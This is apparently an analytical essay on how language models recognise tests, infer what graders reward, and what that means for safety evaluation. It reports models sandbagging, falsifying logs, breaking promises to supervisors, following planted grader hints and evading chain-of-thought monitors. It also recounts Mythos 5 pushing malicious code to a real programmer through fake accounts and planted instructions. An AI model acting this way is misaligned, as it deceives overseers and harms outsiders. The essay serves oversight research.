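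*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe for evaluation was more accurate in larger Qwen models, rising from 71% with 0.6 billion weights to 86% with 14 billion and 100% with 30 billion. But the test prompts began by stating that the answer would be scored, and the others by stating that a friend was asking casually. The larger models kept better track of what they had been told, which takes no inference. Larger size also didn't guarantee higher accuracy, since the probe was only 71% accurate in Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights. In two of the Qwen models, steering toward "evaluation" made the answers more informal, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

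All this supports the suggestion in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that evaluation awareness is a collection of partly related phenomena rather than a single property that a model has or lacks.

### Asking the strongest models

Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues ask them. They assembled 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, ranging from short chats to long coding sessions. A model reads each record and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the interaction served a real workflow or assessed a model. The share of answers that favor a test becomes the record's score:

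P(eval) = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ,

where K is the number of questions and vₖ is 1 if the answer to question k is "test" and 0 otherwise. Questions that worked well for one model could fail for another, so the researchers chose the best set for each model on a fifth of the records.

The twelve models tested had AUROCs between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each closed family, the newest model did best. OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Claude's rose by more, but the oldest Claude model tested was also from a smaller line. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best model reached 0.83 on a different set of records, compared with about 0.92 for people.

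The assistant's writing style also affected these judgments. In one experiment, six models rated how test-like coding sessions seemed, with the same six models as the assistants. Although all the sessions were real use, the identity of the assistant explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The effect remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. The researchers traced it mainly to how the assistants wrote, and less to what the users had asked for. Even frontier models therefore judge whether a conversation is real partly by the assistant's style, which is poor evidence of what the user wants.

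Answers to different questions about the same records didn't always agree, which the average score doesn't show. On records from a software benchmark and from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the interaction. When asked where the records came from, it answered "test" about nine times in ten or more. Both answers may be defensible, since a benchmark can reuse a problem that somebody once needed solved. But a reasoner who had accepted "this is a test" as the explanation would probably also conclude that the motive was testing.

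The method also gives the model the hypothesis that a record comes from a test, so it measures whether the model selects that hypothesis, not whether it would generate it. Mentioning a test may also make the model more likely to conclude that it sees one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose the AUROC partly because it depends only on the order of the records, which doesn't change if the question raises every score by the same amount. This doesn't solve the problem if the question affects ambiguous records more than clear ones. They also assume that models answer honestly. They treat the result as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to recognize one spontaneously.

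An AUROC also doesn't account for how common tests are. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real jobs for tests, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. If one job in a hundred is a test, only about 4% of the jobs it labels as tests are tests. An agent that ignored how rare tests are would often suspect ordinary users of testing it, even if it did well on the benchmark.

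### What developers report

Developers usually report stated awareness in system cards, the technical documents they publish with new models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recount that Anthropic reported a rise in stated awareness from 20% to 80% over the course of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. A rate that high can spoil a test. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

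According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stated awareness of alignment tests in 43% of samples, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 16%. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Forkast gives 41.1% at high reasoning effort. These figures measure how often a model mentioned being tested, so they don't show that the ability to recognize tests fell and then recovered. A model that reasons at greater length has more opportunities to mention a test, and the samples may not have come from the same tasks. Newer models generally did better in *EvalDetectBench*, so the drop to 16% more likely reflects what GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down than what it could detect.

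OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's summary, which says the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read the chain of thought. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without writing that it was, and concludes that people should presume later Astra models are always aware unless OpenAI changes course. That is a sensible precaution for someone designing a test, but this comparison doesn't establish that either model recognizes every test, and it doesn't show how often they mistake real work for a test.

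In September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI also advised readers to interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

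## How models infer what graders and developers want

An agent that recognizes a test still has to work out what counts as passing. If the Example Corp folder is a test, its builder may want the agent to leave the password alone. Or the builder may be measuring whether the agent can break into systems, and want it to use the password. The folder could look the same in both cases, so the agent has to guess the builder's purpose.

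### Goals as explanations

When we attribute an intention to somebody, we use abduction, with their action as the evidence and their goal as the hypothesis. For example, if somebody left a payroll password where a payroll agent would find it, that is the surprising fact in Peirce's schema, and the hypothesis is that they wanted to tempt the agent.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. They describe a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand that nobody saw, or she may simply be erratic. Baker and colleagues propose that observers choose among such explanations by running a model of planning backward. Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that would achieve it, while *inverse planning*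 starts with the actions and finds the goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

This is Bayes' theorem with goals as the hypotheses, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood comes from assuming that people are roughly rational, so the better an action serves a person's goal, the more likely they are to take it. A number called β sets how strong this tendency is, and a person with a high β nearly always takes the best available action.

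In these terms, "a careless engineer left the password there" combines an innocent goal with a low β, and "a developer planted it" combines a high β with the goal of testing the agent. A low enough β can explain almost any action, but it doesn't make any particular one very probable.

In one of their experiments, 16 people watched animated dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. When a dot went around a solid wall, people at first rated goals A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap on the direct route to B and the dot still went around, they rated B less likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The version of the inverse planning model that best matched their ratings allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. For comparison, Baker and colleagues also tested a simple rule that the goal is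 whatever the dot last moved toward. This rule often gives the same answer as inverse planning, so they included paths on which the two disagree. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023), inverse planning models can also come close to people's judgments about others' beliefs, preferences and habits.

### An ordinary instruction

Writing an instruction is also an action, and following it requires the same inference. Suppose the payroll agent's user writes, "Make the export tests pass." The agent could satisfy the literal instruction by deleting the checks inside the tests. The user probably wants an export that works, but might only want a report that shows every test passing, perhaps for a demonstration that afternoon. Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

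| What the user wants | Prior | Probability of writing these words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working export | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Only a passing report | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

People who want a working export have many ways to ask for it, so any one of them is fairly unlikely to use these particular words. The wording therefore raises the probability of the second reading from 5% to 17%. The agent should still repair the script, because most people who write this want it repaired.

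Now suppose the agent has spent its training on exercises in which a program ran the tests and rewarded any pass, however the agent achieved it. It might then give both goals a prior of 0.5. The products become 0.10 and 0.40, and the probability that only the report matters rises to 80%. The agent reads the same sentence and reasons just as correctly, but now concludes that it should cheat.

A developer can't solve this by training a model to stop guessing what people want, because the model has to do that to follow instructions. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes models of teaching in which the teacher chooses examples with the learner in mind, and the learner interprets them with the teacher in mind. Psychologists have extended this approach to how listeners understand speakers. A model trained by reward is difficult to oversee because it could infer the wishes of several parties: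 the user who wrote the request, the developer who decided how the model should behave, and the grader who gave the score.

### Metagaming in o3

In tabletop games, players metagame when they choose a character's action using knowledge from outside the game. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published in March 2026 by Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI), applies the word to models that reason about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the scenario in the prompt. By this definition, the payroll agent metagames if it leaves the password alone because a monitor might notice, even if it believes the firm is real. It also metagames if its guess about the grader is wrong. It doesn't if it considers only what the prompt explains about the grading.

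One study examined OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during training that rewarded capability, before any safety training. A second language model read the chains of thought and flagged those that contained metagaming. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 showed awareness that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. On difficult engineering tasks, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task, so the model increasingly thought about graders even where it didn't suspect a test of its alignment.

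Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked more closely at five environments. For three, they report how often the model metagamed at the end of capability training and how often OpenAI's released version of o3 did.

| Environment | The model's situation | End of capability training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | It has to fix software, but the task can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
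| Log Falsification | Its readings exceed a limit, and it is under pressure to falsify them | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | It learns that a high score will block its deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

The other two were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a survey about upgrades. In the survey, the model answers in private and then has to send a copy to a safety board, which will deny the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking.

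The table's two columns show results before and after safety training, whose effects varied widely. In Log Falsification, metagaming almost disappeared and the share of samples with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned to stop writing about graders. In Sandbagging QA, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

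OpenAI reports that metagaming also rose slightly during the more recent training of GPT-6 Astra, and that the rise varied with the dataset, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique of the company's evidence, says that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of its attempts at one test with a planted vulnerability. OpenAI says this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

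### Where models rarely metagame

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. In a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, monitoring and manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample from ChatGPT, the figure was about 0.03% of the model's turns. These figures come from different models and count different units, so they can't be compared. They may also be too low, because a monitor can miss metagaming and a model may metagame without writing it down.

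The researchers also saw almost no reasoning about grading in very simple coding tasks and single-turn chats. Another environment asks the model to take a normally alarming action, such as deleting a folder, but makes clear that the user has permission. In the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, they say that the model reasoned at length about grading in only one of roughly a hundred variants, a request for a realistic phishing email for a training course.

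One informal explanation from the research team is that a model metagames when doing so would have raised its score during capability training. If a task is clear and permitted, the model can just do it and gains nothing by thinking about the grader. If the task is impossible or its instructions conflict, the model can't tell from the literal request alone what will score well. If this explanation is right, metagaming starts with something that doesn't fit, much as Peirce thought abduction does.

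### Guesses about guesses

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy environment in which the instructions and an apparent grader disagree. In one version, a user asks for a random odd number, but what looks like stray metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A copy of o3 from late in capability training reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

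The model probably doesn't follow the hint only because it is conspicuous. When the researchers renamed the reward field and reworded the instructions, the late copy still followed the hint more often than an earlier copy or the released o3 did. When they wrote the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language, the late copy sometimes decoded and followed it. In some versions of the prompt, they told the model outright that following the hint would be misaligned, or that humans would review the reasoning of any model that did so, but neither warning reduced the rate to zero.

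The chains of thought could be very long. The model considered what its makers wanted, then what they wanted it to *think* they wanted, and sometimes went further. It dismissed the warning about human review as a bluff, reasoning that nobody would read so much data.

The model did an impressive job of generating hypotheses. The researchers had planted the metadata, and a reasoner who never considered that possibility would have been choosing from a bad lot. But the model selected poorly among its hypotheses. Three explanations account for the metadata about equally well, so the choice between them depends on the priors. A real grader may have leaked into the prompt, in which case the model should answer with an even number. The researchers may be testing whether the model obeys the user, which calls for an odd number. Or they may be testing whether it is clever enough to exploit the hint,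 which calls for an even one. Thinking of a fourth explanation, or going one level deeper, adds no evidence. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes the same problem in theories where people reason about each other's reasoning. Such theories typically allow many solutions, and choosing one requires something outside the theory. Here, the model could have relied on the user's plain request.

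The model's treatment of the warning has a similar flaw. The size of the dataset is a fair reason to doubt that anyone will review the answer. But if a model can dismiss every warning as a bluff, no warning can count as evidence against its hypothesis. When the researchers varied the stated chance of an audit, the model's behavior changed somewhat, but it sometimes exploited the hint even when an audit was almost certain. At best, this weakly meets the standard proposed earlier, that choices should follow the probabilities.

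The survey environment provides further evidence that the model can generate hypotheses without selecting well among them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that over capability training, the model considered an ever wider range of hypotheses about what the environment rewarded, but took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. Elsewhere, it often found an interpretation under which the developers had wanted a misaligned action. If it chose that interpretation because of the action it would permit, it wasn't choosing the best explanation of the evidence.

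This assumes that the written reasoning produced the answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't tell directly from the chain of thought why the model took a misaligned action. The nested guesses could also be a search the model abandoned at an arbitrary point, or text that had no effect on a choice it had already made.

### Habit or theory

A skeptic could say that the model has no theory of its grader, and that it now talks more about graders and hidden tests because such talk happened to come before outputs that training rewarded.

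Some of the evidence fits this reading well. o3 used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, for almost anything to do with deception or evaluation, and in the five environments it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It also came to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. Capability training made the model raise the question of oversight more often, but according to a footnote by OpenAI, the model did not become significantly better at telling real records from test records when asked.

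Schoen and Nitishinskaya reply that if the model mentioned graders more often only because it was writing more, metagaming should rise with the length of the reasoning. In Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the length stayed about the same. The model also began to search its environment for a grader, so the increase showed up in its behavior too.

The researchers' best reply comes from changing one detail of Sandbagging QA. In the usual version, a score above a threshold blocks deployment, which gives the model a reason to do badly on purpose. The altered version removes that reason by blocking deployment when the score is *below* the threshold. Both versions tell the model it is being evaluated. A habit triggered by the word "evaluation" should therefore have grown in both, but the researchers found a significant increase only in the usual version.

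This rules out the simplest kind of habit, but a skeptic could still say that training taught the model to talk about its grader in situations where cheating is rewarded. None of these replies shows that the model's view of the grader affects what it does. In defense of the study, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* points out that the study doesn't call metagaming harmful or misaligned in itself. A model may think about its grader and still do what the user asked. To find out whether such thoughts affect its behavior, researchers have to change them.

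### Giving a model opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They made two copies of a model, gave them opposite beliefs about the grader, and compared what the copies did.

They instilled the beliefs with *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true. One set of documents reported that OpenAI's automated code graders favor list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The documents described only what somebody rewards or prefers and never showed a model acting on it, because the model being trained could have copied that behavior. They used roughly 4,600 documents for each side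 of a belief.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much easier, but models doubt such statements. In one example from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. Both models were responding to a grader they had inferred rather than the one described in the prompt, so their answers revealed little about how they would treat a grader they believed in.

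The researchers also had to deal with inferences from one party's wishes to another's. In early experiments, they changed beliefs about one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing them. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader rewards may reasonably infer that users want it too. So in the main experiments every copy learned about two parties who disagreed. In one copy the grader (G) preferred a feature f and the other party (D) preferred its opposite, and in the other copy the preferences were reversed:

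grader gap = rate of f (G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate of f (G wants not-f, D wants f).

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader, negative if it follows the other party, and near zero if it ignores both. When averaging over many tasks, the researchers converted the rates to log odds, because a feature that already appears 95% of the time can't become much more common.

The experiments began with matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Documents set the grader against another party, which could be users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The researchers tested four copies of o3, saved at different points in its capability training, on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew over training against every other party. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other,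 the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later copies hadn't simply become more obedient to whoever the documents described. The growth in the grader's favor was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

### Promises and reward

A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other condition reversed this. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

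| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The late copy was already breaking its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, so the documents about completion didn't teach it to lie. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. The instruction example suggests that it broke its promise because capability training had already given it a strong prior that graders reward finished tasks.

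To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's own leaning.

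They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards that led them to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

The researchers conclude that reward-based training can make models more reward-seeking, and that such models may act against their developers' intentions when they expect a reward for it. They expect the problem to grow as developers use more of this training. The evidence that it grows over training comes from a single run. The copies of o3 had received no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often the released o3 breaks promises.

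### Why changing a belief is better evidence

A chain of thought may not reveal why a model acted. In the researchers' tests of reward-seeking, two copies of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions. OpenAI acknowledges the same limit in its measurements of GPT-6 Astra. A monitor judges whether the model's behavior followed from its thoughts about oversight, but that judgment depends on interpreting the text and doesn't establish what caused the behavior.

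In the belief experiments, the two copies start from the same model, read documents of similar length and structure, and face the same task. They differ in what they believe graders and developers want, so a difference in behavior is good evidence that the belief caused it, whether or not the model mentions the belief. Semmelweis reasoned the same way when he compared death rates before and after medical students began disinfecting their hands.

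The comparison has two weaknesses. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief, and the researchers didn't check this broadly on unrelated tasks. Models also sometimes failed to recall the documents while working, so a small gap could mean either that the grader's preferences don't influence the model or that the model didn't recall them. Neither problem easily explains why the gap grew so much between the early and late copies of o3. The researchers considered whether later copies had learned the documents better, and found that this didn't account for the change.

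These results answer much of the skeptic's case, because a habit of talking about graders wouldn't make a model keep its promise in one condition and break it in the other. The skeptic could instead propose a more flexible habit of doing whatever graders are said to reward. But a model with that habit would use a belief about the grader to choose suitable actions on a new task, which is much of what a theory of the grader would let it do.

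The researchers supplied this belief, so the experiments don't show that the model can arrive at such a belief by abduction. The experiments tested how the model uses a hypothesis about the grader, and the toy environment is better evidence about how a model generates one. Even with the belief, the model has to work out whether it applies to the task. In one transcript, the late copy of o3 recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and considered whether it was in a test of that rule, in which case it should admit that it couldn't finish. But it assumed that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail if it stopped there. It concluded that this could not be such a test, promised never to use the tool, and then used it.

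In that transcript, the model chooses between explanations by working out what one of them implies and rejecting it. But the choice depends on a guess that the grader runs unit tests, which the model never checks. Højmark and colleagues chose the transcript by hand, so it shows how the model can reason about a grader but not how often it does.

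## What the ability to explain means for oversight

Suppose the payroll agent passes every test its developer sets. It leaves planted passwords alone, keeps its promises and admits its failures. If the agent is good at explaining what it sees, these results may not be a safe basis for concluding that it will behave as well at a real firm.

1. A model that explains its observations well will form accurate hypotheses about its overseers, including when they are testing it and what they reward.
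2. The model's conduct depends on those hypotheses.
3. Good conduct in tests is therefore weak evidence of good conduct in use.

The conclusion follows only if both premises are true of the same model and that model behaves better when it suspects a test. If it behaved worse, tests would make it look more dangerous than it is.

### How well models explain their own situation

Many models in earlier experiments explained things badly. They usually stuck to a wrong first answer, overlooked complicated hypotheses, and noticed oddities without finding the cause. Some also held false beliefs that were hard to correct. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls a test in which Apollo Research wanted OpenAI's o4-mini to believe something about its successor. The model wouldn't accept that there was an o4 or an o5 and insisted that the next model would be GPT-5, so Apollo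 had to change the whole scenario.

More recent evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The models issued commands as if to real computers and websites, but a simulator made up the responses. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 inspected the certificate (a digital proof of identity) of what looked like GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It reasoned that either this was the real GitHub or the practice network had somehow obtained a genuine GitHub certificate, which it judged impossible, so it concluded that the site was real. This was the best of a bad lot, because neither explanation was the true one, that the simulator had made up the certificate. Claude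 Opus 5 did consider whether the simulator had made up the result of its certificate check.

OpenAI's newer models recognized the fabrication much more often. In under 10% of runs, GPT-5.5 stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise may be because the newer models are more willing to mention the possibility, but they were right that the results were fabricated.

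A model can recognize a test and still misjudge what its overseers want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly infers it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. The first premise was doubtful for most models of 2025. It is becoming true, though models are improving faster at recognizing tests than at working out their purpose.

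### Changing the belief that a test is under way

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning to delete remarks that it might be in a test. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehavior became more common. It became less common when the researchers inserted such remarks, copied from other transcripts, into reasoning that lacked them. The effect was clear but far from total. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may have had several goals at once, or that deleting the remarks didn't remove everything that led the model to make them.

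Anthropic found something similar by altering activations. Its researchers identified features that grew stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content, and suppressed some of them. According to Hobbhahn, suppressing the features for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more.

However, the results of changing activations can be misleading, as Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They studied neurons, the individual numbers inside a network's layers, mainly in the open model QwQ-32B. They looked for those whose values differed most between sentences about being tested and other sentences in the same chains of thought. When they fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average values, the model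 almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. These results could mislead readers into concluding that the model had been refusing because it thought it was in a test.

But refusals also fell in responses that never mentioned a test, and the loss of the written remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. One of the neurons promoted words like "refuse" and "avoid", and another promoted both "test" and "careful". The researchers then suppressed the same neurons while preserving the part of their output that encourages refusal. Mentions of testing stayed rare, but the model recovered about half of the lost refusals, so about half of the drop came from weakening refusal directly. An unwritten belief about being tested may account for some of the rest.

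Anthropic's experiment may have the same flaw. The experiment by Apollo and OpenAI avoided this problem by changing only text, but a passage copied from another transcript may introduce more than the idea of a test. The best evidence for the second premise is still the experiment in which a late copy of o3 mostly stopped breaking its promise once it believed that graders reward honesty. Some models' conduct does depend on their beliefs about oversight, but the strength of the effect varies. Being told that a task was a benchmark sharply reduced shortcuts in Fable 5.2 but hardly affected Fable 5.1.

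### Ability without a motive

An honest cashier gives the right change whether or not they spot a mystery shopper. Spotting one is useful only to a cashier who sometimes steals and wants to keep the job. Likewise, an agent that never uses a password without permission will act the same way however confident it is that the folder is a test.

The second premise holds only if something the model pursues depends on whether it is being tested. The model may have learned in training to pursue high scores, in which case knowing what the grader checks helps it. Or it may have a goal that it expects its developer to remove if the developer notices it. Being good at explanation produces neither motive. If a new model is better at recognizing tests, a bad motive would be harder to detect, but this does not show that the model has one.

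A model could also behave differently in tests without any motive, if training has made it cautious whenever text looks like a test. This would make test results misleading too, but evaluators could deal with it by changing what their tests look like. A model pursuing a goal, however, would respond by looking for new signs that it is being tested.

### The attack that continued

In July 2026, AISI set Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model attacked a programmer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the programmer's project, created fake accounts to press for its approval, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers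 in UK cyber test*, the programmer rejected the code. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

The model had called its targets "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. This suggests that it attacked because it thought they weren't real people. Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools. During long tasks, a model's history is periodically condensed into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added clarifications stating or suggesting that the programmer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

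Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with 16 clarifications, so the added facts didn't change its attack rate. They did change what it said when it was asked directly about the same situation. Once it had about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack.

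If the attack had depended on the belief that nobody real was involved, it should have become rarer as the evidence against that belief grew. Mythos 5 may not have believed the clarifications while it was working, and this time the environment really was simulated. But it accepted them when questioned. A question may make a model consider facts that it overlooks in the middle of a long task, much as ChatGPT solved the altered puzzle about the farmer's boat only when told to read carefully. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about real-world harm.

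The replay is good evidence that a model's accurate hypothesis can fail to affect its behavior. It is weaker evidence against the second premise as a whole, because the researchers varied whether the victim was real but not whether anyone was checking the model's behavior. A model's behavior could depend heavily on whether anyone is checking it, even if it doesn't depend on whether the victim is real.

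Newer models may be doing that. In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which considered it in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. To find out, researchers would have to change the newer models' belief that someone is checking, as Apollo and OpenAI did, and see whether the attacks return.

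### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new model is safe. A safe model passes a given test 99% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time. These numbers are invented. After five independent passes, Bayes' theorem gives

P(safe | five passes) = (0.9 × 0.99⁵) / (0.9 × 0.99⁵ + 0.1 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.996.

The chance that the model is unsafe has fallen from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 275. But if an unsafe model would recognize every test and behave well in it, it would also pass 99% of the time. Both kinds of model would then be equally likely to pass, so the probability that this one is safe would stay at 0.9 however many tests it passed.

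Real models probably fall in between. The middle row of this table assumes that an unsafe model recognizes each test with 80% probability and passes half of the tests it doesn't recognize.

| Tests an unsafe model recognizes | Its overall pass rate | Probability of "safe" after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.996 |
| 80% | 89.2% | 0.938 |
| All | 99% | 0.900 |

In the middle case, it would take 33 passes to provide as much assurance as five did when the model recognized nothing. Even 33 is optimistic, because it assumes that whether the model recognizes one test is independent of whether it recognizes the others, and tests from one developer often share the same quirks. If there is an 80% chance that an unsafe model recognizes the whole set and a 20% chance that it recognizes none of it, the probability that the model is safe can't rise above about 0.918, however many of the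 tests it passes. A few tests by outsiders with different habits would then provide more assurance than another thousand by the developer.

Failures are still informative. In the middle case, one pass raises the probability that the model is safe only from 0.90 to 0.91, but one failure lowers it to 0.45. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. They cite an OpenAI report of simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, so models write this in real settings too. A failure counts for less, though, if the test is so obviously fictional that a safe model would also break the rules, as people do in games.

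### The harm in a wrong explanation

Overseers would not necessarily be safer with models that explain things badly. A model has to infer what people want in order to do it, as with the instruction to make the export tests pass. A wrong hypothesis about its situation can also do damage by itself. If the payroll agent mistakes a real firm for a test of its hacking skills, it may break into the payroll. If it mistakes an urgent repair for an exercise, it may leave the job half done, so people won't be paid.

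Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to outsiders. In these exercises, the overseers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that was better at explaining what it found could have corrected the overseers' wrong hypothesis. This would have helped only if the model also acted on the correction, which Mythos 5 failed to do in AISI's replay.

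### Overseers also have to explain

AISI's researchers had to use abduction themselves to explain why Mythos 5 acted as it did. They concluded that the model probably engages in "motivated reasoning", drawing whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. Their main evidence is the reasons Mythos 5 gave when they asked whether the programmer was real. They identified 15 kinds of invalid reason. For example, the model noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. It argued that the exercise must be solvable, so its route through the programmer must be part of the design. It also treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year was 2026.

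The model most often judged the project to be planted because it contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which the model took for bait. Järviniemi and colleagues call this reasoning invalid because a human programmer who uses such assistants would explain the file equally well. That seems too strict. If every planted project had such a file and one in five real hobby projects did, finding the file would raise the odds that a project was planted fivefold. The model's bigger mistake was to neglect the prior probability, which is low because hardly any projects on GitHub are bait for an AI agent.

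All the invalid reasons favored the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them, but anchoring might. A model that has settled on "planted" will also make errors in one direction, as Lombrozo's students did when they misremembered the frequency of the disease they had chosen. To distinguish anchoring from motivated reasoning, researchers could set a task that the model can complete only if the person is real, such as finding an independent reviewer. Motivated reasoning should then produce bad arguments that the person is real. If the model still leaned toward "simulated", anchoring or habit would be the better explanation.

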